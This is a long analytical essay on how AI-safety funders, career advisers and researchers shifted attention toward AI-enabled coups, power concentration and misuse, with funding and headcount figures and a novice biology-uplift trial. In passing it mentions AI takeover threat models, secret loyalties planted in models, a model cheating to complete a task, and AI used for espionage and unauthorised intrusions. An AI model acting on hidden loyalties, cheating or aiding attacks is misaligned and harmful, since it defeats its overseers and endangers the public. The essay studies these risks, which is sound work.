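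But an argument stays vague if nobody works on it. The takeover argument was also vague until Bostrom wrote a book about it and Carlsmith broke it into premises. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues asked for people to work out the neglected scenarios in more detail. That could take only a few people. Three authors replaced Karnofsky's hand-waving about lock-in with a long technical document. Three also wrote the coups report, and they could draw on decades of research by political scientists. The community could have funded most of the work for that report in 2019. The most likely exception is the work on secret loyalties, because the report's case for them relies on later experiments with deceptive models.

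People read these arguments and often agreed with them, but few changed what they did. Clarke and colleagues noted that readers seemed to have appreciated Christiano's and Critch's stories of failure, and Dafoe's agenda came from one of the community's central institutions. Yet *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) still asked researchers to look beyond human-level AI, and Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) found that discussions of AI risk still often neglected catastrophes that build up through many smaller disruptions.

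Some of them may also have had good reasons to wait. Caplan's estimate was low, Dafoe himself thought domestic politics mattered less if AI came soon, and a small field can't pursue every item on a fifty-page agenda. These reasons could justify having few people work on the subject, but they don't explain very well why nobody worked on it full-time.

The length of the delay depends on the argument. Nearly seven years passed between Dafoe's sentence about soldiers and the coups report, and the community could have used most of that time to develop the idea. For slow loss of control, the gap between Critch's story and the gradual disempowerment paper was just under four years. Vagueness explains this second delay less well than it first appears to, because the 2025 paper offered no concrete research plan either. If the lack of one had been the main obstacle, it should have met much the same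 response as Critch's story.

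## How far did people, money and career advice actually move?

Career advice moved furthest. 80,000 Hours still placed long-lasting dictatorship below its top problems in June 2024, but by January 2026 it ranked extreme power concentration second among the world's problems. People and money moved much less, although leading figures in the field said in early 2026 that they wanted more of both devoted to the problem.

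### From "sometimes recommended" to second place

80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism in 2020 among problems outside its main priorities. Hilton wrote a short profile of it for the organization in September 2022, less than a month after his long profile on AI. He wanted researchers to test Caplan's argument and look for kinds of surveillance that leave room for privacy and public oversight.

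Clare (2024) replaced this with a much fuller article, *Stable totalitarianism*. For the worst case to happen, he wrote, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Using a "highly simplified calculation", he estimated the chance of all three happening at below 1%. He kept the rating at "sometimes recommended". A forum version, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, called the risk an "emerging challenge", the organisation's label for problems that may be extremely pressing but are still poorly understood.

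Estimates of the probability of a lasting totalitarian regime depended heavily on how it was defined. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus noted that Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the whole world forever at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus's own probability for a regime that controls "a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future" was considerably higher, though he hadn't thought about it much.

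80,000 Hours (2025) first published a profile on AI and seizures of power on 24 April 2025, the month the coups report came out. The original version, *AI-enabled power grabs*, was short, had no rating and, according to a footnote, was largely based on the coups report.

Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced that power grabs were near the top of the list. The new profile replaced the one on stable totalitarianism because the organisation wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent, including some that weren't totalitarian in the traditional sense.

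A full-length profile, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, followed in December 2025 and gave the problem the site's top rating, "Recommended - highest priority". It broadened the problem beyond power grabs to include economic routes, such as a company growing richer than the rest of the world combined, and what Hadshar called epistemic interference, meaning anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and acting together against it. The coups report had mostly set the economic routes aside.

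Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduces the list as it stood that January, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Power concentration was still second in June.

| Date | Profile | Rating or place |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | "Sometimes recommended" |
| June 2024 | Stable totalitarianism, rewritten | "Sometimes recommended"; an "emerging challenge" in October |
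| April 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | No rating; near the top of the list from June |
| By June 2025 | Gradual disempowerment | No rating; an emerging problem |
| June 2025 | Catastrophic AI misuse | No rating; an emerging problem |
| December 2025 | Extreme power concentration | "Highest priority"; second on the list |

The profile of gradual disempowerment, which summarises the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, is much more tentative. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, and that nobody yet knows which interventions would work best. It mainly recommends more research, and suggests that people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science may be particularly useful.

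The misuse profile, which 80,000 Hours released as a narrated article on 24 June 2025, is more detailed than the other two but also has no rating. By June 2026, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed gradual disempowerment and misuse under "Emerging priorities", and power concentration among the "Core problems". Misuse gets more priority than this placement suggests, because 80,000 Hours treats engineered pandemics, the form of misuse it worries about most, as a separate core problem.

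#### What the jump in rating means

Some of the rise comes from a broader topic. Clare's estimate covered only a totalitarian regime that conquers or captures much of the world and never falls. Hadshar's topic includes any small group that ends up making all the important decisions, whether or not it rules as a totalitarian state. More scenarios fit that description, so the problem could move up the list without anyone becoming more worried about permanent totalitarianism. Hadshar gives no overall probability to compare with Clare's.

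The list also ranks problems by how much good one more person could do. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure in June 2025 how likely or severe power grabs would be, but thought they might still deserve more consideration from its readers than AI takeover because so few people were working on them. A problem that ranks high for that reason should fall in the list as more people work on it. 80,000 Hours added that power grabs might look less pressing once more people had studied them, or might add little danger if others dealt with the remaining risks.

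Misaligned AI stayed first on 80,000 Hours' problem list when AI-enabled power concentration joined it in the top two. The problems that lost ground were mostly ones that have little to do with AI. *Our list of the most pressing world problems* explains that since a decision in April 2025 the organisation has stopped actively investigating issues unrelated to the effects of advanced AI. The June update also removed building effective altruism and global priorities research to make the list simpler. This shift away from other causes was a larger change in the career advice than the addition of a second AI danger.

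### A top priority that most people shouldn't work on

Hadshar's main advice is surprisingly modest for a problem with the highest rating. She recommends that most people keep the risk in mind for now, especially those working at AI companies or in AI policy, who might accidentally concentrate power through decisions made for other reasons. She thinks people well placed to work on the problem directly should do so, and that this is "pretty likely" to be their best option.

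One reason is that the field can't absorb many people yet. Hadshar isn't confident enough in any intervention to direct many people to it, and there are few jobs. She does point to some early research agendas, such as training AI systems to obey the law and auditing them for tampering.

The other reason is that the work can backfire. A detailed account of how to seize power with AI could give somebody the idea, or persuade rivals to move first. Safeguards can also create new risks. More government oversight of AI companies will make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but may make it easier for an official. Hadshar suggests talking about "power concentration" rather than the more inflammatory "power grabs", and prefers work that a plotter couldn't use. A transparency rule would help a plotter less than a detailed threat model.

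The first reason is partly circular. Hardly anyone has tried to solve the problem, so nobody knows which solutions work. Career advisers therefore hesitate to send people, which keeps the number trying low. Takeover research had the same difficulty twenty years ago and overcame it because a few people accepted poor career prospects and built the first organisations. The risk of backfiring would remain even if many people had already joined, and it is a good argument for recruiting slowly.

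Hadshar warned against reading too much into the profile. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing it, she described it as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk, but presented it as an interim overview because people who worry about power concentration disagree about what the threat is. Some expect a deliberate seizure of power, and others expect power to concentrate mainly through economic forces. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure, some worry about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

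### Who did the new work?

Most of the people who worked on this concern were already in AI safety. Davidson had worked at Open Philanthropy before he joined Forethought, and Finnveden, Hadshar, Krueger and Duvenaud were also already in the field.

The organisations are tiny. A count of AI safety organisations from September 2025, compiled from their websites, gives these figures:

| Organisation | Founded | Staff working on AI safety | Connection to the new risks |
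|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2018 | 8 | Published the coups report |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | 2023 | 5 | Led the gradual disempowerment paper |
| Formation Research | 2025 | 2 | Studies the risk of lock-in |

The 2018 date refers to the Forethought Foundation, so Forethought is better described as an older organisation that changed direction than as a product of the new concern. These 15 people don't all work only on power concentration and gradual disempowerment, but even if they did, they would make up just over 1% of the people in the count.

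Very few people started an organisation because of concern about coups. The same count includes 30 technical groups founded from 2023 onwards, with about 240 staff between them. ACS and Formation Research account for seven of those staff. The largest groups are the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire, which test what AI models can do or study how they work inside. Some of that work is still relevant to coups, because it would help an auditor find a secret loyalty in a model.

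If the difficulty of retraining had been the main thing holding the field back, newcomers should have taken up the subject first. Instead, people with long records in the community wrote the founding documents. This doesn't refute the idea that retraining was hard, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were strategy researchers, who can change subject more easily than engineers.

The coups report and 80,000 Hours's April profile and December rating come from one small circle, so they are not three independent judgements. 80,000 Hours notes that Hadshar, who wrote the profile recommending the problem to job seekers, is a researcher at Forethought. She had earlier helped write the report that made the case for worrying about coups. 80,000 Hours names Forethought and Coefficient Giving among the groups whose research and advice it mainly draws on when it compares problems, and Coefficient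 Giving is also its largest funder. 80,000 Hours could still have rejected the argument, and its editors presumably read it critically.

### How many people?

Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who did so full-time. 80,000 Hours still described power grabs in March 2026 as "a completely new field with only a handful of people working on it". The descriptions may differ because the topics differ in breadth, or because the second was out of date.

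For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* guesses that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the number for many other risks is "in the tens". If "a few dozen" people working on power concentration means between 24 and 48, then 20 to 40 times as many work on alignment and control. A few dozen is also a very small share of all the people working on AI risks of any kind, which the organisation puts at under 10,000.

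The September 2025 count gives some idea of how the whole field grew.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

On these figures, the shift from technical research to policy was far larger than any shift towards power concentration. Policy work grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half. Some of that growth may not be real, since nearly 300 of the policy people counted in 2025 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, and the 2025 list may simply cover more organisations. Policy researchers can also work on any of the risks, so the growth doesn't show which ones they work on.

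The count also misses academics who work on AI safety without using the label, because it covers organisations known for AI safety. And it probably includes people it shouldn't. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 staff, but one of its researchers thought maybe a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors like these could change the share of people who work on power concentration from 3% to 2% or 5%, but not to 20%.

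### Why a small share can hide a large change

Many newcomers to a growing field can choose a new area while its overall makeup barely changes. Suppose 1,000 people all work on established topics, the field grows by 25% a year, a tenth of newcomers choose a new area, and nobody leaves or switches.

| Year | People entering | Entrants who choose the new area | Field at year's end | Total in the new area | Share |
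|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 25 | 1,250 | 25 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 313 | 31 | 1,563 | 56 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 391 | 39 | 1,953 | 95 | 4.9% |

The new area started with no one, and one in ten newcomers to the field has joined it. After three years it has 95 of the field's 1,953 people, or about 5%. Its share keeps rising towards 10% but is still below 9% after ten years. For the new area to make up a quarter of the field in three years, about half of all newcomers would have to choose it. It would grow faster if people already in the field switched, but that is harder to achieve.

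Growth of 25% a year is realistic. The number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, which works out at 26% a year.

The example makes the low headcount less damning. Between 2022 and 2025 the field gained about 700 people. If power concentration gained 36 over the same period, it accounted for about 5% of the growth, compared with 3% of the whole field. The true share among newcomers must be lower, because some of the 36 were veterans who changed topic. But the period includes more than two years before the coups report existed, and a much larger share of the people who entered in 2026 could have chosen power concentration without changing the totals much yet. Finding out would require asking each year's entrants what they work on.

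Career advice mainly affects newcomers, so its effects should show up among them first. But advice to keep a risk in mind doesn't redirect anyone, and a policy researcher who follows it would still be counted as working on something else. When she drafts a contract between an AI company and a defence ministry, for example, she might reduce the risk of a coup by adding a clause that prevents one official from controlling every system. Hadshar mostly asks for this kind of change, and headcounts can't capture it.

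### How much money?

As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, for work on AI-enabled power concentration. She added that more funding was available privately.

There is no matching figure for misaligned takeover alone. The nearest comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field. It reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. That is 88 times the $4 million, but the comparison is crude and exaggerates the gap:

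- The $351 million pays for plenty of work that isn't about takeover, and some of it, such as better security at AI companies, also makes a coup harder.
- The $4 million leaves out all private grants, including whatever pays the salaries of the few dozen people who already work on the problem.

A few dozen salaries alone would come to several million dollars a year at ordinary research pay, so the real ratio is probably well below 88.

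Later funding is hard to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, split its main 2026 round into three tracks named Main, Freedom and Fairness. It had expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track but recommended $31.2 million, more than twice the Main track's total. It recommended another $8 million through the Fairness track.

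Grants in the Freedom and Fairness tracks totaled $39 million, nearly ten times the 2025 round. Given the tracks' names, some of that money probably went to work on power concentration, but "freedom" could as easily mean privacy or open-source software. Without a review of the individual grants, these totals show only that a large increase in funding for work on power concentration in 2026 is possible.

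Even a large increase in funding for power concentration might not raise its share of the total, because funding for the wider field is growing too. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's funding for the wider field to rise from $409 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. Funding for power concentration would have to grow from $4 million to about $10 million to keep the same share.

Some funders have also put money into preventing misuse. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, which Althaus co-founded, lists it as one of three aims within AI safety, along with the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Macroscopic gave $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no grants of this kind in 2025. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million in 2026, and the foundation's interests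 include defences against biological and cyber attacks. Both funders' totals include money for work other than preventing misuse. Both are outside Coefficient Giving, and together they could spend many times as much as all known grants on power concentration.

### What leading figures wanted in February 2026

Two surveys asked people at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, where resources should go.

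The larger survey took place before the meeting, and its organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for example a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average score, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 (73%) wanted it to get more or much more. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

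Respondents were split on misalignment, despite the negative score. Those who thought AI would probably be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected this later leaned quite strongly towards spending less. The score therefore doesn't show that the field's leaders had lost interest in misaligned AI. A sizeable group wanted more work on both dangers.

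Respondents could also pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. These answers are consistent with concern about coups and dictators, but also with several other views, including that technical research already has plenty of money.

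One commenter on the published results thought the survey mostly amplified existing voices. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one intellectual cluster. By his account, prominent members of that cluster circulated memos favouring work on human takeover, the organisers put those memos on the reading list, and the attendees then agreed with them. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups he considered separate from the cluster, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and machine learning academics.

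One of the organisers accepted that some people had read the memos first but doubted that it made much difference. The organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably formed opinions long before or answered before reading anything. This is a reasonable reply about the memos, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the guest list.

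The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who expects the field's budget to grow can answer "more" for every risk, while someone who assumes a fixed budget has to take from one risk to give to another. That makes a slightly negative score for the largest recipient almost inevitable. Respondents can also answer "more" while wanting very different increases. One who wants power concentration to go from 3% of the field to 4% gives the same answer as one who wants 15%, unless the second chooses "much more".

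MacAskill's smaller survey avoided some of these problems. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and who works at Forethought, asked people at the summit to imagine that they were assigning one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. They ranked nine areas, and he combined the rankings by giving points for each place:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
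2. Risks from misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on how people reason, coordinate and decide, tied with governance after the arrival of human-level AI
5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between agents who can't communicate
9. The governance of outer space

He attached "massive caveats". Only 16 people answered, and those who chose to respond probably weren't typical. The survey also doesn't independently confirm the other one, because both drew on people at the same event and some may have answered both. It does add a direct comparison, in which power concentration narrowly or comfortably beat misaligned AI as the best place for the next talented person.

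Like the 80,000 Hours list, this is a judgement about what the next person should work on. MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into extreme human power concentration. He suspected that people had become interested in power concentration partly to correct this imbalance.

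His figure is a guess, and he put a question mark after it. The headcounts support it fairly well, since they imply that 20 to 40 people work on alignment and control for each person working on power concentration. The crude comparison of grants also falls within his range. If he is right, power concentration gets between 1% and 9% of the combined total. The 16 people who ranked it first were therefore recommending a change that the field had hardly begun to make.

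Opinion in early 2026 was well ahead of resources, at least among the people who came to the summit. It is harder to tell how far opinion had moved, because nobody had asked the same question before. The 2020 survey of researchers didn't have a separate scenario for an AI-assisted seizure of power. Some of the people who wanted more work on it in 2026 may have wanted it all along.

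## Did concern about misuse grow for different reasons?

Concern about misuse rose in the same years as concern about coups, but researchers could test some of the claims behind it. They can test whether an AI system helps people with a dangerous task, but they can't run a similar experiment to see whether a general with a robot army would stage a coup. If the field responds to evidence, the response should be easiest to see in its concern about misuse.

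The community had an early warning about misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), written after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, surveyed how people might use AI to do harm. Its 26 authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and about a dozen other organizations. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, and they sorted the threats into three domains: digital (such as automated hacking), physical (such as drones) and political (such as surveillance and propaganda). They considered only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or might within five years.

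Biology later became the main worry, but it wasn't one of the three domains. The political domain overlaps with what people now call power concentration, and Brundage and colleagues thought its risks were most serious in authoritarian states.

### Thresholds and institutes

AI developers added misuse to their rules in 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards. The thresholds covered misuse as well as AI systems acting on their own, but neither company set one for an AI's ability to help someone seize power.

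Some of the same people were involved, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who coauthored the 2018 report while at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The five-year wait was probably because no chatbot in 2018 could have given anyone useful help in a laboratory. That explanation works less well for the coups report, most of which didn't depend on having a capable model.

Governments turned to misuse at about the same time. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and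 announced a new team on criminal misuse.

Ten days later the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained the change to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He said that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months, but he also said that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the change as a government turn towards military and security uses of AI.

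The institute's new name is poor evidence that its work changed. Kyle said in the press release that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start. Concern about misuse didn't replace the older worry either. Kyle told the committee that risks could also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

### Safeguards before proof

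OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, and that it treated the model as High as a precaution.

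Concern about misuse did have test scores to support it. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that Agent got four out of ten questions right on one hard biology test, against 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices using AI scored only 28%, an early hint that people might not get the full benefit of a model's abilities.

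A post for the testing organisation METR (2026) explains why such scores mattered so much. Companies used to argue that their models were safe because they did worse than experts, and they could no longer argue this once the models beat the experts. The tests therefore removed the main reason for thinking that AI wasn't dangerous, though they didn't prove that it was.

### A trial with 153 novices

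No one yet knew whether any of this helped a person at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

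Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
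| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people finished the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In the trial, people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a large help.

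So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI triples the odds or does nothing. A null result had a 27% chance of occurring in the first case and about a 95% chance in the second, so her belief in the tripling should fall from 50% to

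0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) ≈ 22%.

If she had instead been considering a doubling, it should fall only to about 40%. The median forecaster had predicted roughly a tripling, so the result should have been a real correction.

### Did concern fall?

The forecasters' concern fell slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The researchers asked again three months later, after revealing the result. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

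It's hard to say whether that change is too small. Much of the 0.3% may have had nothing to do with AI, since the question also covers laboratory leaks and attacks by trained biologists. Someone who thought AI accounted for a third of the risk would only go from 0.3% to 0.2% if they stopped worrying about AI entirely. The forecasters' estimates did at least move in the right direction, and they moved closer together.

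Outside the survey, there is little sign that concern fell. The Hindustan Times article describes the null result but also reports that biosecurity specialists had "grown more fearful in recent months". In April 2026, Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* covered a warning that AI could now design and run biological experiments. The article mentioned that GPT-5 had run 36,000 such experiments through a robotic laboratory. A trial of novices can't determine how dangerous this capability is, because a robot doesn't need the manual skills that novices lack.

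Some people questioned whether novices were the right people to test. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and comes sooner. That is a reasonable argument, but it was made after the negative result. OpenAI's own threshold was about novices, and much of the concern had come from a fear that AI would let amateurs do what only experts could do. The negative result must count as some evidence against that danger if a positive one would have counted as strong evidence for it.

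A better reason to stay worried is that the models in the trial were already old when the result came out. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a later analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND found that the models had often given participants wrong advice. Better models could fix that problem, though they would not improve participants' manual skills.

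Developers are even slower to change their safeguards in response to good news. They add safeguards when they can no longer rule out danger, and a null result from a small trial doesn't rule it out. The METR post, whose author helped run the trial, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but it still urges companies to build safeguards before any trial shows a need. This makes sense if safeguards are inexpensive and the possible harm is enormous. It also means that a decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence of what people believe than a forecast is.

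### Cyberattacks

Evidence about hacking accumulated faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. This was a report of actual misuse rather than another test score, though outsiders had to rely largely on the company's account.

The UK institute published results in April and May 2026 from its cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks where testers let a model attempt an attack from start to finish. Testers can run the same range on each new model and see how much further it gets. The biology trial, by contrast, took four people more than a year to set up and run, and METR counts four new leading models released during that time. A range is an imperfect guide to real attacks, because the owners of a real network may notice an intruder and block the attack.

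In October 2026 the UK government announced £130 million for defences against cyberattacks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. By then ministers had evidence from outside mock networks, as AI agents had broken into real organisations without authorisation earlier that year. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, connects the announcement with a rush to patch two serious software flaws that AI had helped to find. Hacking is the area where funding seems to have followed evidence most closely, although governments were spending heavily on cyber defence long before concerns about chatbots arose.

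### Who paid?

Governments and companies supplied most of the large sums. The same British package put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, £120 million into the AI Security Institute and £65 million into disease surveillance and countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million, mostly as credit for using their models, which presumably costs them less than the stated amount. In 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant round for work on AI-enabled power concentration, and it was worth $4 million.

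The British money is only partly a response to AI misuse. The government's description of the lab's aims, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes faster vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. Both would be useful even if terrorists never used chatbots.

Philanthropy and the safety community mattered more at the start, and they still matter for the research. An Open Philanthropy employee coauthored the 2018 report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio helped fund the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. The METR post describes finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. The British government also hopes philanthropists will contribute to the new lab.

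So most of the growth in misuse work is weak evidence of how the safety community allocates its own resources. The community's main career adviser published its profile of AI misuse in June 2025, well after the first thresholds.

Governments and AI companies had their own reasons to fund work on misuse. Governments already have departments for disease, crime and espionage, and an AI company would face terrible publicity if a customer used its product in a massacre. Work on power concentration has no such sponsors, because the people best able to pay for it are heads of government and the owners of AI companies, whom it is meant to restrain.

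### Why nobody can run this trial on a coup

Even for biological weapons, researchers have measured only part of the risk. The trial tested skill but not motive, which may matter more. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim suggests first asking why terrorism is so rare. The article adds that the few people who want to commit such attacks rarely have the expertise. The trial was worth running because AI might supply that expertise.

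Researchers can test parts of the coup argument too. They can plant a secret loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it, check whether models refuse to help with a plot, or count how many AI developers are close to the leading one. But the argument also depends on whether officers would stop a president who had robot soldiers, and whether courts and legislators would act in time. Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on either question.

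Waiting to see what happens is hardly better. If the chance of an AI-enabled coup were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. A decade without a coup would therefore do little to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from no risk.

People who worry about coups could still copy one part of the biology work, in which Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would respond to results that didn't exist yet. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Someone who expects one developer to pull far ahead could likewise write down now how much less she would worry about a coup if ten companies were still level in 2028.

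## What changed in the world that could justify the shift?

Longtermists give great weight to how today's choices affect the very distant future. Many of them used to concentrate on events that could kill everyone. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2026, Hutchinson (2026) asked why so many now worried about dangers that humanity would probably survive, such as extreme power concentration. She had talked to people about it and sorted what she heard into two lists.

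Her first list contains changes in the world that would justify the shift:

- Alignment looks more promising than some people expected.
- AI has progressed continuously and fairly fast.
- The US government is in worse shape than people expected it to be when transformative AI arrived.

The second contains causes that could change people's views without justifying the change: the visible struggle over OpenAI, a more divided United States, and the needs of a wider coalition. She also suspected that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasoning behind it.

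Her evidence that a shift happened is mostly her own impression. One commenter agreed about the past two years but remembered effective altruists being unusually focused on extinction just before that, so some of the change may be a return to older habits.

AI takeover also doesn't necessarily mean extinction. MacAskill replied that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species survives past 2100 is over 50% and maybe 80%, because keeping some people alive would take very few of a powerful AI's resources. In his view, AI safety is about who guides the future. Someone who agrees can shift their concern from AI takeover to human takeover without changing their mind about extinction, but they still need a reason to think the relative importance of the two takeover risks has changed.

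### When the evidence arrived

*AI-enabled coups* came out on 15 April 2025, but work on it probably began in 2024. Only evidence from before that work began could have prompted it.

| Evidence | When it arrived | Relative to the coups report |
|---|---|---|
| Many researchers doubt that one AI will suddenly dominate the world | By August 2020 | Over four years before |
| Chatbots understand vague requests | From November 2022 | Over two years before |
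| OpenAI's board fails to remove its chief executive | November 2023 | 17 months before |
| The US government turns against AI safety rules | From January 2025 | Three months before |
| AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company | By May 2026 | About a year after |

Later evidence can still justify later decisions, such as the top rating that 80,000 Hours gave extreme power concentration in December 2025.

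### Did alignment turn out to be easier?

Hutchinson writes that ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all. Now a model can take a short, vague request and work out what the user wants. Where its goals differ from ours, people can often make sense of them, as when a model cheats to complete a task. She attributes this to language models picking up a lot of human concepts.

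This evidence came early enough, but it is weaker than it looks. In the older argument, the AI already understands people well, because it has to fool the people who judge it. Better understanding makes an AI less likely to misread its instructions and pursue something strange as a result, but it doesn't show that the AI will care about what people want when it could score higher by ignoring them.

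If alignment is easier, AI takeover becomes much less likely relative to takeover by a small group of people. Suppose that AI systems take over 40% of the time if alignment fails, and that a small group takes over 10% of the time if it succeeds. Someone who gives alignment an even chance of success puts AI takeover at 20% and human takeover at 5%. If she becomes 80% confident in alignment, both risks are 8%. AI takeover has gone from four times as likely as human takeover to equally likely, even though the 40% and 10% assumptions haven't changed. This example overstates the effect somewhat because it leaves out plotters who wrongly believe that their AI is loyal.

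Hutchinson adds that more people now work on alignment, so an additional person may achieve less. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the value of an additional researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working, it fell by about half over that period, even if alignment is as hard as ever.

### Enough time to plot

Hutchinson's second reason is that the speed of AI progress affects who has time to act. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan to seize control of it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. At speeds in between, a few people have time to see that control of AI would be valuable and make plans, while legislatures are still working out what to do.

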